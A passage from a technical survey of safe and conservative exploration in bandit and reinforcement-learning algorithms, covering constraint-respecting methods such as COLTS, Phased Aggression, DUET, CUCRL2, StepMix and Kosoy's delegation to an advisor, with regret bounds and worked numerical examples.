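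The number of fallback rounds is again of order log T, despite the difficulties above, because Moradipari and colleagues assume that the best action does at least as well as the baseline on the side quantity. In a drug trial, this would mean that the most effective treatment is at least as gentle on the liver as the standard one. Let ν be the amount by which the best action exceeds the baseline on the side quantity. The evidence that the learner needs to certify the best action is proportional to 1/(ν + αq)², just as it was to 1/(Δ + αr)² when the constraint applied to the reward. Because ν is at least zero, the best action always has slack of at least αq.

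The reverse is often true. Suppose the standard treatment has a liver score of 0.5, α is 0.2, and the best permitted treatment scores exactly 0.4. Then ν = −0.1 and αq = 0.1, so the best permitted treatment is exactly at the limit, and no finite amount of evidence is enough to certify it. A learner that wrongly assumed ν = 0 would still protect patients, because it would play only certified actions, but the regret proof would no longer apply.

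### What small violations buy

A learner that doesn't know any safe action cannot guarantee that it will always stay within the limit. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, therefore allow violations but keep the total small. They add up each round's excess over the limit and count safe rounds as zero, so a round far below the limit can't offset one above it.

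Their learner is optimistic about both reward and safety, so it permits an action if any credible weights would make it safe. In the dosing example, it divides the limit of 0.2 by the lowest credible side effect per unit instead of the highest. The first two patients therefore get the full dose of 1, and their expected side effect is 0.5, two and a half times the limit. The dose then falls to 0.47 after 100 patients, 0.42 after 1,000 and 0.41 after 10,000.

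This learner never gives less than the best safe dose as long as its confidence intervals are correct, so it loses no benefit. Its excess side effect totals about 75 over 10,000 patients. The pessimistic learner had no excess but lost 166 in benefit, which corresponds to a side effect of 83 at 0.5 per unit of dose. The two learners are about equally far from the limit, on opposite sides.

Chen and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. For every algorithm there is a problem in which either the regret or the total violation is of order √T, even if all clearly wrong choices are easy to rule out. After t rounds, a learner can locate the edge of the safe region only to within about 1/√t, so it keeps falling short of the edge or overshooting it. Under mild conditions, their doubly optimistic algorithm has regret of order log²T and total violation of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

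If only the excess above a small fixed tolerance counts, however, the total violation is also of order log²T. With a tolerance of 0.01, or 5% of the limit, the doubly optimistic learner in the dosing example has no more violations after about 1,500 patients, and its total excess above the tolerance is about 13.

Chen and colleagues argue that such tolerances are realistic because patients' health usually responds gradually to a small additional side effect, engineers build safety factors into their designs, and a limit on the average side effect already lets some patients exceed it. This is a good defence of the small overshoots later in the run, but not of the treatment of the first two patients. Their model does allow for hard limits that the learner knows in advance, such as a maximum dose from animal studies, which would rule out the most dangerous early choices.

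*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm with regret of order √T and no violation after a fixed number of rounds. This looks like a compromise, but Chen and colleagues class it as a guarantee on the running total, not on each round.

### Thompson sampling with and without violations

The doubly optimistic algorithm is very hard to compute because it has to search over all credible safe regions. Gangrade and Saligrama estimate that a standard simplification would require solving (2d)^{m+1} optimisation problems per round for d features and m limits. With nine features and nine limits, that is about 3.6 trillion problems per round.

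Their own method, COLTS, replaces the search with random draws. In each round, it adds a random vector to the estimated reward weights and subtracts the same vector from the estimated weights of every cost, then solves the problem as if the perturbed weights were correct. A draw that makes the best action look more rewarding therefore also makes it look safer under all the limits. If the draws were independent, each additional limit would increase the chance of excluding the best action.

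S-COLTS, the version that never breaks the limit, starts with a known safe action and moves the proposed action towards it until it can certify the mixture. The actions don't have to form a convex set, as long as the learner can scale each of them back. A trial of several separate drugs would qualify if the doses are adjustable and a zero dose is safe. Without this scaling, a learner facing unrelated arms under a stagewise constraint could never try an untested one.

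R-COLTS, which allows violations, needs no safe action. It draws several perturbations per round and follows the one that promises the highest reward.

| Algorithm | Must know a safe action | Regret, up to logarithms | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPLB (Pacchiano and colleagues) | yes | d√T/s₀ | none in expected cost |
| S-COLTS (Gangrade and Saligrama) | yes | (1 + g₀/s₀)·d^{3/2}√T | none |
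| Doubly optimistic (Chen and colleagues) | no | log²T under mild conditions | √T |
| R-COLTS (Gangrade and Saligrama) | no | d^{3/2}√T | d^{3/2}√T |

The table omits a term for S-COLTS of order d²g₀/s₀², which hardly grows with T. The no-violation guarantees hold with high probability.

Gangrade and Saligrama tested both versions on a problem with nine features and nine limits, in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. S-COLTS never broke a limit, although its settings allowed a 10% chance of failure. It had slightly lower regret than an earlier Thompson sampling method with the same guarantee, and each round took about a fifth as long.

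With a single draw per round, the version that allows violations had a median regret of about 600 and a total violation of roughly 3,300. The violation averaged 0.066 per round for the worst of the nine limits, each of which was 0.27, so the learner exceeded that limit by about a quarter on average. Total violation can be large over a run of practical length even when it grows only with √T.

Optimism about safety also helps when the aim is to identify the best permitted policy rather than to earn reward while learning. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu) uses an optimistic estimate of the set of permitted policies for this purpose. One of its two algorithms needs as few samples as theoretically possible when the required confidence is very high.

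Changing contexts remain a problem for learners that must never break the limit. A dose that is safe for one patient may be dangerous for another, so a single action with slack in every round is unlikely to exist. Gangrade and Saligrama think it is more realistic to assume a safe policy that adapts to the context. The learner would then need to know the policy's slack for each new patient, because the slack determines how far the learner can move away from the policy's choice. If patients arrive at random from a fixed population, the learner could estimate the slack by regression. For arbitrary sequences of patients, Gangrade and Saligrama say the problem is open.

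## Adversarial rewards and fixed loss allowances

The algorithms described so far assume that each action has a fixed expected reward, at least for a given context, so past rewards help predict future ones. This assumption fails if a competitor reacts to the learner's actions or if tastes shift in ways that nobody can model. In an adversarial bandit, each arm's reward can be any number between 0 and 1 in each round, and an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm may choose these rewards. Regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the best single arm over the whole run.

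The learner has to randomise, because an opponent that could predict its next choice could set that arm's reward to zero and all the others to one. A standard algorithm, Exp3, gives each arm a weight and draws an arm with probability proportional to its weight. It then estimates each arm's loss. For the arm it played, it divides the observed loss by the probability of the draw, so a loss of 0.5 on an arm played with probability 0.02 counts as 25. For the other arms, the estimate is zero. These estimates are correct on average, and Exp3 lowers each arm's weight according to its estimated losses.

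### A squared penalty

Wu and colleagues study this setting with a baseline whose reward is always μ0. Confidence bounds have no meaning here, so their safe-playing strategy tracks the total reward received. In round t, it lets an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm choose if the total so far is at least (1−α)μ0t, the amount required by the end of that round. Otherwise, it plays the baseline. The constraint therefore holds with certainty, as it does for the GenCB algorithm of Du and colleagues.

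The regret proof needs only one property of the underlying algorithm, a high-probability bound R̂_t on its regret that holds in every round t and grows more slowly than t. Consider the last fallback round, t. The earlier fallback rounds earned exactly μ0 each, and the other rounds together fell short of the baseline by at most R̂_t. The total was therefore at least μ0(t−1) − R̂_t, yet the check failed, so it was below (1−α)μ0t. Combining the two gives

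$$\alpha\mu_0\,t\ <\ \hat R_t+\mu_0$$

If R̂_t is about √(Kt), this can hold only up to a round of order K/(αμ0)². Each fallback round can add up to 1 to the regret, so the constraint adds regret of order K/(αμ0)², up to logarithms, compared with K/(αμ0) in the stochastic case. For the running example, the adversarial and stochastic expressions equal 1,600 and 80 at α = 0.1, and 160,000 and 800 at α = 0.01. With the published constants and δ = 0.01, the adversarial bound on the added regret is about 65 million for a run of 10,000 rounds.

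When the arms' mean rewards are fixed, the learner avoids the squared penalty because it either falls back often with little regret each time or rarely with more regret each time, depending on the baseline gap. An opponent can make fallback rounds both frequent and high in regret by keeping the alternatives slightly below the baseline while the learner explores, then giving one of them a reward of 1 whenever the learner falls back. The check depends only on past rewards, so an opponent who sees those rewards knows when a fallback round is coming. Against such an opponent, the squared penalty seems to result from the strategy itself rather than from a weakness in the proof, though a different strategy might avoid it.

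Wu and colleagues left open whether the gap comes from the algorithm, the analysis or the problem itself, and no later paper appears to have closed it. They note that a version of Exp3 by Lattimore, which starts with most of its weight on a favoured arm, has much lower regret but can guarantee the constraint only for the final total. Up to logarithms, the constraint again adds regret of order K/(αμ0). If the squared penalty is unavoidable, the reason must be the requirement to meet the constraint in every round, although that requirement did not change the worst-case order when the means were fixed.

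*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) studies a related problem in environments with states, where the losses are adversarial but the constraint applies to random quantities with fixed means. It proves that exploring away from a safe baseline adds an unavoidable amount of regret, which grows as the baseline's slack shrinks. The result doesn't settle what happens when the constraint applies to the adversarial reward itself.

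### From a fraction to a fixed sum

A constraint with α = 0.1 lets the learner in the running example lose up to 500 over 10,000 rounds and up to 50,000 over a million. That suits a firm whose costs scale with its revenue. A firm with only a fixed cash reserve needs a different rule, which keeps the total loss against the baseline below a limit that stays fixed or grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

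Lattimore's Pareto regret frontier describes what such a rule costs in a bandit problem. Let B_i be the learner's worst-case regret against arm i, meaning the most by which it can fall short of always playing that arm, whatever the means are. Up to constant factors, a learner can achieve a given combination of these regrets over n rounds if and only if every arm i satisfies

$$B_i\ \ge\ \min\left\{n,\ \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{n}{B_j}\right\}$$

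A small B_i on the left requires large values of B_j on the right. With five arms and 10,000 rounds, a learner that treats all arms alike can have a regret of 200 against each, since 4 × 10,000/200 = 200. If its regret against the baseline may be at most 10, the sum over the other four arms must not exceed 10, so its regret against each of them must be 4,000 if it treats those four alike.

| Regret against the baseline | Regret against each other arm, 10,000 rounds | Regret against each other arm, 1,000,000 rounds |
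|---|---|---|
| same as for the other arms | 200 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 800 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a fixed allowance, regret against the other arms grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An allowance that grows like log n hardly helps. Over a million rounds, that allowance is about 14 and the regret is still 290,000. The table leaves out constants, and the lower bound Lattimore proves is roughly a hundred times smaller than the table's figures, but it grows at the same rate.

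The learner can't do much better by favouring a second arm as well. If the regret against the baseline is 10 over 10,000 rounds, the next smallest regret must be at least 1,000, the one after that at least 2,000, and so on, again up to constants. Lattimore concludes that a learner essentially has to choose one arm to favour.

Suppose the baseline has a mean reward of 0.5 per round and the only other arm has a mean reward either 0.01 higher or 0.01 lower. A learner allowed to lose at most 10 in total relative to the baseline can try the other arm at most 1,000 times, because that arm might be the worse one. Detecting a difference of 0.01 through noise with a standard deviation of 1 takes on the order of 10,000 trials. The learner therefore has to stay with the baseline even when the other arm is better, and forgoes 0.01 per round for the rest of the run. The fractional constraint avoids this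 because its allowance keeps growing, so the learner can eventually run the 10,000 trials.

### When the learner sees every reward

The conflict arises because a bandit learner sees only the reward of the option it chooses, so it must risk losses to learn about the others. In the full-information setting, a learner divides its money or its probability among the options, often called experts, and then sees what all of them earned. For example, an investor who holds one stock can still look up the price of every other.

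Ordinary full-information algorithms still lose more against a baseline than they need to. In *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) give an example with two experts. One earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while the other earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Both earn T/2 over T rounds, as does any fixed mixture of them. A standard algorithm earns about √T less, because each time the first expert earns 1, the algorithm moves a little weight to it just before that expert earns 0.

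Their algorithm, Phased Aggression, limits the loss against any fixed mixture to a constant. It divides its weight between the baseline mixture and an ordinary learner, and increases the learner's share only after the baseline has proved inferior. Suppose the ordinary learner's regret is at most R = 128, a valid bound for five experts and 10,000 rounds. One version of the scheme works as follows.

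1. The learner starts with a weight of 1/128. Even if it falls behind the baseline by the full 128, the mixture loses only 1.
2. The phase ends when some expert is more than 2R = 256 ahead of the baseline. The learner is within 128 of that expert, so it is more than 128 ahead of the baseline, and the mixture has gained more than 1.
3. The weight doubles and a fresh learner starts. The second phase can lose 2, or end with a gain of more than 2, and the amounts double with each phase.

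A phase that could lose 8 begins only after earlier phases have gained more than 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so the total loss against the baseline is never more than 1. Regret against the best expert is at most about 2R per phase, and there are eight phases, so total regret stays below 2,000.

The protection generally multiplies the regret against the best expert by a logarithm, making it of order R log R. Part of that factor is unavoidable. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order √T against the best expert must, in the worst case, also have regret of order √T against the average of all experts. Even a regret of √(T log T)/10 against the best expert forces a loss against the average that grows as a small power of T.

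A fixed R makes the learner slow when the environment is benign. If the baseline trails the best expert by 0.1 per round, as in the running example, the baseline takes 2,560 rounds to fall 256 behind. After 10,000 rounds, the weight has doubled only three times, and the learner makes up 6% of the mixture.

The COMPASS-Hedge algorithm, from *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), therefore finds R by itself. It starts with R = 2 and doubles R only when the learner's observed regret exceeds it, restarting each time with a small weight on the learner. When rewards are random and one expert is clearly best, an ordinary learner's regret settles at around (log A)/Δ, where A is the number of experts and Δ is the gap between the best and the second best. Here that is about 16. With R = 16, a phase takes 320 rounds instead of 2,560, and four doublings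 of the learner's weight give it almost full control.

The loss against the baseline is then of order log²T instead of constant. Regret against the best expert is of order √T log²T in the adversarial case and (log A)(log²T)/Δ in the random case. The adversarial guarantee requires that the opponent's reactions to the learner's past choices stay small in total.

Hu and colleagues tested COMPASS-Hedge on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, with an S&P 500 index fund as the baseline. It stayed close to the fund and kept up with NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight, while ordinary Hedge algorithms had large regret against both. The test was favourable because it used a single price history with an unusually clear winner.

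### Baselines that already try everything

Lattimore's limit applies when the baseline is a single arm. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, avoid this limit with a randomised baseline that plays every arm with probability at least p. Playing this baseline provides data about all the arms and, by definition, loses nothing relative to it.

In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with probability one third gives an expected payoff of zero against any opponent, even a bad one. A learning algorithm can exploit a bad opponent, but over T rounds it risks losing on the order of √T to a good one. Müller and colleagues ask whether a player can risk losing only a constant amount and still win an amount proportional to T from an opponent who plays badly. A fractional constraint wouldn't help such a player, because the loss it permits grows with every round.

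Their algorithm is Phased Aggression with losses estimated as in Exp3, by dividing each observed loss by the probability of playing that arm. These estimates can be huge for an ordinary bandit learner, which may play some arms very rarely. Here the baseline keeps at least half of the weight until the final phase, so no arm's probability falls below p/2 and no estimate exceeds 2/p. By the same argument as before, the expected loss against the baseline over T rounds is at most 1, and regret against the best arm is of order √T/p, up to logarithms.

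Some dependence on p is unavoidable. A learner that stays close to the baseline plays the rarest arm about pT times, so it can detect an advantage only if it is larger than about 1/√(pT). Missing an advantage of that size for the whole run gives a regret of T/√(pT) = √(T/p). Müller and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with p = 0.02 and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 7,000 and their upper bound is 50,000.

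One test of the method used Kuhn poker, a three-card game, over 1,000 rounds. The safe strategy never uses some of the actions and plays each of the others with a probability of at least one third, so the learner was limited to the actions the safe strategy uses. Against an opponent who bluffed too often, the safe strategy won nothing. An ordinary learning algorithm lost money at first and then began to win. The new algorithm kept to the safe strategy until it had enough evidence, then won at the same rate without the early losses.

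The problem is much harder when p is small. Suppose Zonlex already shows its main page to 92% of visitors and each of four alternatives to 2%, with the same means as in the running example. With the published settings for a million rounds, R is about 90,000, so the baseline would have to trail the best page by 180,000 before the first doubling. It trails by 0.104 per round, or 104,000 over the whole run, so the learner would almost certainly keep its starting weight of 1/90,000.

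### DUET: two tests and three guarantees

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, by the same three researchers as COMPASS-Hedge, combines the self-adjusting budget with bandit feedback. Its algorithm, DUET, also works when the learner chooses several arms at once, such as the roads in a route, provided the learner sees the loss on each chosen arm. The baseline then has to cover every arm but not every combination. For example, a baseline that chooses at random between the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} provides enough information to learn about the pair {1, 3}.

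For a learner that picks one arm per round, DUET starts with a budget of R = 2 and gives the learner a weight of 1/R. After every round it applies two tests to the estimated losses since the last restart.

- If the learner's loss exceeds that of the best fixed arm by more than R, DUET doubles R and restarts the learner with a weight of one over the new R.
- Otherwise, if the baseline's loss exceeds that of the best fixed arm by more than 4R, DUET doubles the learner's weight and starts a fresh learner.

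The order of the tests matters. When the weight doubles, the learner has just passed the first test, so it is within R of the best arm and more than 3R ahead of the baseline. Let r be the weight times R, which takes the values 1, 2, 4 and so on as the weight doubles. Each completed phase gains more than 3r, and the phase in progress can lose at most 2r. For a given R, the estimated loss against the baseline is therefore at most

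$$2r-3\left(1+2+\dots+\tfrac{r}{2}\right)=3-r\ \le\ 2$$

R can double only about log T times, which gives the first of three guarantees. The expected loss against the baseline after T rounds is at most

$$2\left(3+\left\lceil\log_2\frac{2T}{p}\right\rceil\right)$$

For p = 0.02, this bound is 46 after 10,000 rounds and 60 after a million. It is small enough to use as it stands, which is unusual in this subject.

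The other two guarantees bound DUET's regret against the best arm, up to powers of log T, by order √(T/p) for adversarial losses and 1/(pΔ) when losses are random with a unique best arm. DUET can be used without knowing the length of the run, the gap Δ or which of the two cases applies. In the adversarial case, the bound's dependence on p matches the lower bound of Müller and colleagues, although that lower bound assumes a constant loss against the baseline.

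| Algorithm | Sees | Baseline must cover | Expected loss against the baseline | Adversarial regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased Aggression (Even-Dar and colleagues) | all rewards | nothing | constant | √T |
| COMPASS-Hedge (Hu and colleagues) | all rewards | nothing | log²T | √T |
| Phased Aggression with estimates (Müller and colleagues) | chosen action only | every action | at most 1 | √T/p |
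| DUET (*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*) | chosen arms only | every arm | log T | √(T/p) |

The learning guarantees are much weaker in practice than the safety guarantee. The adversarial bound contains the cube of a logarithmic factor, which is 30³ = 27,000 for a million rounds and p = 0.02, so the bound far exceeds the number of rounds. The safety guarantee also holds only on average at any fixed time, so a single run may lose more. The safe-playing strategy of Wu and colleagues has a looser limit but stays within it with certainty in every round.

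### What happens without coverage

Proposition C.1 of the same paper shows that DUET can't do without coverage. The baseline always plays arm 1, which loses exactly ½ per round. Arm 2 loses 1 with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and otherwise nothing. Let B be at least 1 and at least as large as the learner's expected loss against the baseline over T rounds whenever arm 2 is the worse one. Then either B is at least √T/30, or for some ε the learner's regret when arm 2 is better is at least

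$$\frac{T}{330\,B}$$

The argument is the same as in the two-armed example above, but with explicit constants. For B = 20 and a billion rounds, the regret is at least 150,000, almost five times √T. For a million rounds, the lower bound is only about 150, well below √T, so the proven conflict appears only in very long runs.

A firm with a single fixed page could try to create coverage by showing each alternative to a small share p of its visitors and treating the mixture as its baseline. In the running example, this mixture earns 0.2p less per round than the main page. With p = 0.02, the difference is 4,000 over a million rounds. DUET's limit of 60 is additional, because it is measured against the mixture rather than the main page. To reduce the difference to 10, the firm would have to lower p to 0.00005. The unavoidable regret, roughly √(T/p), would then be about 140,000, more than the 100,000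 it would lose by never changing its page.

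## States, episodes and irreversible actions

A bandit learner faces the same arms tomorrow whatever it plays today. Reinforcement learning deals with problems in which actions affect the situations the learner faces later. For example, a warehouse manager who orders too little this month starts the next one with empty shelves. Reinforcement learning usually models such problems as Markov decision processes. In each step, the learner sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action, and the learner doesn't know these probabilities at first. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

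Many analyses divide time into episodes of H steps and return the process to its starting state after each one. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over one episode. Each policy then acts like an arm whose mean is its value, so the cumulative constraint applies directly. If the process never restarts, the learner must continue from the state its earlier actions led to.

### Falling back from an unfamiliar state

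Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first analysis of conservative exploration in problems with states. They point out that an action can yield a high reward now and still lead to a state from which the learner cannot match the baseline's return. Switching back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget, because the baseline earns its usual return only in the states it would normally visit. For example, a restocking rule makes its normal profit only once the shelves are full again.

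The constraint takes the sequence of policies the learner has actually used as given. The expected total reward of that sequence, from the original starting state, must be at least (1−α) times what the baseline would be expected to earn by the same step. Comparing policies by their gain, the average reward per step in the long run, would ignore that a policy can earn much less than its gain early on. A constraint on the rewards actually received would be too strict, since even the best policy can have an unlucky start. Averaging over everything the learner might have done would be reasonable, but the learner has data from only one run and can't estimate that average.

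The CUCRL2 algorithm works in phases and follows one policy in each. It uses all its data, including data from baseline phases, to work out which models of the process are still credible. It then proposes the policy with the highest gain under the most favourable credible model, as the unconstrained algorithm UCRL2 does. For the safety check, it computes the proposed policy's lowest gain under any credible model.

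A low estimate of the gain is not pessimistic enough, because the phase may begin in a bad state. The learner also has to allow for the policy's span, the largest difference that the starting state can make to the total reward. A policy with gain g and span s earns at least Tg − s over T steps. If phase j lasts T_j steps and phase k is the proposed one, these bounds lead to the check

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(T_j\,g_j-s_j\right)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\left(t\,g_b+s_b\right)$$

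where t is the total number of steps, g_j and s_j are the pessimistic estimates for phase j, and g_b and s_b are the known gain and span of the baseline. The learner can't tell in advance how long the new phase will last. It therefore lets each phase be at most one step longer than the previous one, and assumes the longest case if the new policy might fall short.

The deduction of a span in every phase has no counterpart in bandits. In Garcelon and colleagues' main experiment, a manager with room for six items faces random demand, and the baseline restocks to four. This baseline earns 0.565 per step, compared with 0.603 for the best policy, and has a span of 0.651. With α = 0.1, a baseline step adds 0.0565 to the budget, so one deduction of 0.651 uses up the budget added by about 12 baseline steps. Because phases lengthen slowly, a run of 70,000 steps has at least 370. If every span were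 0.651, covering 370 deductions would take about 4,300 baseline steps.

This is partly why the proven upper bound on the number of baseline steps grows with √T, whereas in a bandit with a fixed δ it levels off. Total regret is still of order √T, as it is for UCRL2.

The experiment averaged results over 100 runs of 70,000 steps. CUCRL2 followed only the baseline at first, then mixed in exploratory policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2, reaching that stage sooner when α was larger. It never broke the constraint, while UCRL2 often broke it in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. The simulated learner re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data. This improves the safety check, but the regret proof doesn't cover this re-evaluation.

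The proof also assumes that the process is ergodic, which here means that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other. UCRL2 needs only some policy that does so. Under the stronger assumption, the bound depends on the longest expected time that any policy takes to get from one state to another. Suppose there are two states, and one action always switches between them while the other switches with probability 0.01. The fastest policy takes one step to switch and the slowest takes 100 on average, and part of the bound grows with the square of the longer time. An optimistic learner can ignore the slow policy, but a pessimistic evaluation must account for how long a bad state might last. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without restarts needs ergodicity.

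### Regret bounds when the process restarts

Restarts remove the problem of bad starting states. For episodes of fixed length, Garcelon and colleagues prove that the number of episodes that use the baseline policy grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

Yang and colleagues improve this bound with the peak-shortfall argument they use for bandits. The constraint again adds regret of the form C²Δ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)). Here C√T is the regret of unconstrained learning over T episodes, μ0 is the baseline's value over a whole episode, and Δ0 is the gap between that value and the best policy's. They apply this to tabular processes, which have a finite number of states, and to low-rank processes, which can have infinitely many states and whose transitions and rewards are linear in d known features.

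| Process | C² in the lower bound | C² in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, S states and A actions | H³SA | H³SA |
| Low-rank, d features | d²H³ | d³H⁴ |

In the tabular case, the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. Garcelon and colleagues' earlier upper bound had H⁵S²A in place of H³SA. With 20 states and episodes of ten steps, the earlier term is 2,000 times as large. In the low-rank case, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of dH. The squares of the unconstrained regret bounds that Yang and colleagues start from differ by the same factor.

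To satisfy the constraint, the learner must follow the baseline for much longer when the problem has states. With 20 states, five actions, ten steps per episode, a baseline value of 5, a gap of 1 and α = 0.1, it needs about 33,000 baseline episodes, by the same rough estimate that gave 167 baseline rounds for the five-armed bandit.

These results rely on a simplified model of the baseline. In Yang and colleagues' detailed set-up for tabular processes, choosing the baseline gives the learner a fixed, known return and ends the episode at once. The learner therefore learns nothing about the process from baseline episodes and can't switch to another policy partway through one. CUCRL2, in contrast, learns from its baseline phases. With a randomised baseline like that of Müller and colleagues, which sometimes tries every action, the learner might need far fewer exploratory episodes than the lower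 bound implies. The lower bound is most relevant to baselines that follow a fixed routine and never try the alternatives.

### Limits that hold in every episode

A cumulative constraint allows a robot that has walked well for 100 episodes to fall in the next. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, therefore require the policy in every episode to have a value of at least γ, so high returns in earlier episodes cannot make up for a low value in a later one. The baseline's value exceeds γ by κ, and κ corresponds to αμ0 in the earlier notation.

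In a problem where the rewards are known but the transitions are not, the StepMix algorithm moves away from the baseline within an episode.

1. It computes an optimistic policy from the data so far.
2. It forms H + 1 candidates. Each follows the baseline for the first h steps of the episode and the optimistic policy after that, with h running from H down to 0.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the value of each candidate and finds the smallest h for which this bound is at least γ.
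4. If h is zero, it plays the optimistic policy. Otherwise, it mixes the safe candidate with the next bolder one, which switches a step earlier, so that the lower bound of the mixture is exactly γ.

For example, if the two lower bounds are 2.3 and 1.9 and γ is 2.2, StepMix gives the bolder candidate a weight of 0.25. If no candidate, including the baseline, has a high enough lower bound, StepMix plays the baseline, which is known to be safe, and learns from the result.

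A simpler version, EpsMix, randomly chooses the baseline or the optimistic policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. The limit then holds only on average over that choice, as in the lotteries for stagewise constraints. Under StepMix, the return can also fall below the limit in a particular episode, because the constraint applies to the expected return.

Over K episodes, StepMix has regret of order

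$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+H^3S^2A+H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\right)$$

up to logarithms. The first term is the same as without a constraint. Li and colleagues say that the added regret is within a constant factor of Yang and colleagues' lower bound for the cumulative constraint, which has 1/(κ(κ + Δ0)) in place of the last bracket. The factor isn't constant, though. In the example with 20 states, it is 33 at α = 0.1 and 42 at α = 0.01.

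StepMix still improves considerably on OptPess-LP and DOPE, two earlier algorithms that handle general limits in each episode and whose bounds multiply √K by 1/κ. In the example with α = 0.1, the main term of DOPE's bound is about 280 times that of StepMix's. Li and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a small random problem with four states, two actions and three steps per episode. DOPE left the baseline first but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix because it explored less efficiently. OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

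StepMix can also start without a known baseline if it has enough records of some safe policy. It learns an approximately safe policy from the records and then uses that as its baseline. This takes on the order of H⁵SA/κ² recorded episodes, so a strict limit requires far more data.

Later work extends these guarantees. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) covers processes with linear structure. Its algorithm never breaks the limit, the number of episodes in which it uses the safe policy grows only logarithmically, and its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses two alternatives, in which the learner plans each episode with a limit slightly looser or slightly tighter than the true one. This shift adds a term to the regret.

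*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* uses a random mixture like that of EpsMix. If the baseline has slack d and an episode has L steps, the learner explores in each episode with probability at least d/L. With a slack of 0.5 and ten steps, this probability is at least 0.05, so the learner explores at least once every 20 episodes on average.

### Traps

A safety budget only works if the learner can recover what it loses. In a bandit, every play of the baseline adds αμ0 to the budget. In an episodic problem, the restart undoes the effects of the learner's actions on the state, and in CUCRL2's setting, ergodicity guarantees that the learner can get out of any bad state.

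*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a two-state process in which this fails. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the learner where it is. Action b moves the learner to the second state, where it receives no reward and has no way to leave. Kosoy calls such a state a trap.

Suppose that b also gives no reward, the baseline always plays a, and α is 0.1. After 1,000 rounds on the baseline, the budget is 100. A learner that treats the problem as a bandit calculates that one trial of b can reduce the budget by at most 0.9, so the trial easily passes the safety check. But the trial moves the learner to the second state, where returning to a gives no reward. The budget covers 111 rounds, counting the trial, and the learner violates the constraint in every round after that.

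A common measure of regret compares the learner in each episode with the best policy available from the state it has already reached, which can understate the damage from an irreversible action. Suppose each episode is a single round and the learner plays b in the first of 10,000 rounds. Its regret is 1 in that round and 0 afterwards, because all actions in the second state are equally bad. Its average regret is only 0.0001 per round, yet it has given up the entire reward of 10,000 that it could have earned by always playing a.

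Without outside information, no learner can be sure of avoiding the trap. If a and b were swapped, the learner would have the same information before its first move, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two versions. With a known baseline, the learner knows which action is safe, but not whether an untried action leads to something better or to a trap.

### Delegating to an advisor

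Kosoy lets the learner hand individual decisions to an advisor. In each round, the learner either acts or delegates, and if it delegates, it sees what the advisor does and what happens next. The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that destroys long-term value;
- it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability of more than ε.

An advisor can meet both conditions and still perform badly. In a bandit, where no action is a trap, an advisor that picks arms at random qualifies if ε is small enough. Always delegating to that advisor would give regret proportional to the length of the run, so the learner has to learn to do better than its advisor.

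The learner starts with N hypotheses about the process and the advisor's behaviour. At regular intervals, it draws one according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might also take that action under every hypothesis the learner still holds, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor. This test relies on the first condition, under which an action the advisor might take can't lead into a trap.

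The learner drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, because a very unlikely hypothesis could otherwise force it to keep delegating. It may drop the true hypothesis this way, so the regret bound contains a term proportional to ηN, and the learner uses a lower threshold when it plans further ahead.

Kosoy measures the planning horizon by a discount factor γ, which weights a reward n rounds away by γⁿ. With T = 1/(1−γ) as the effective horizon, regret is of order T^{3/4}, and the number of times the learner delegates to its advisor is of order T^{1/4}. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million rounds gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations.

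The regret bound also grows faster than N^{3/2}, so its constants matter. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 27 million rounds, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The analysis also requires a finite number of states and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

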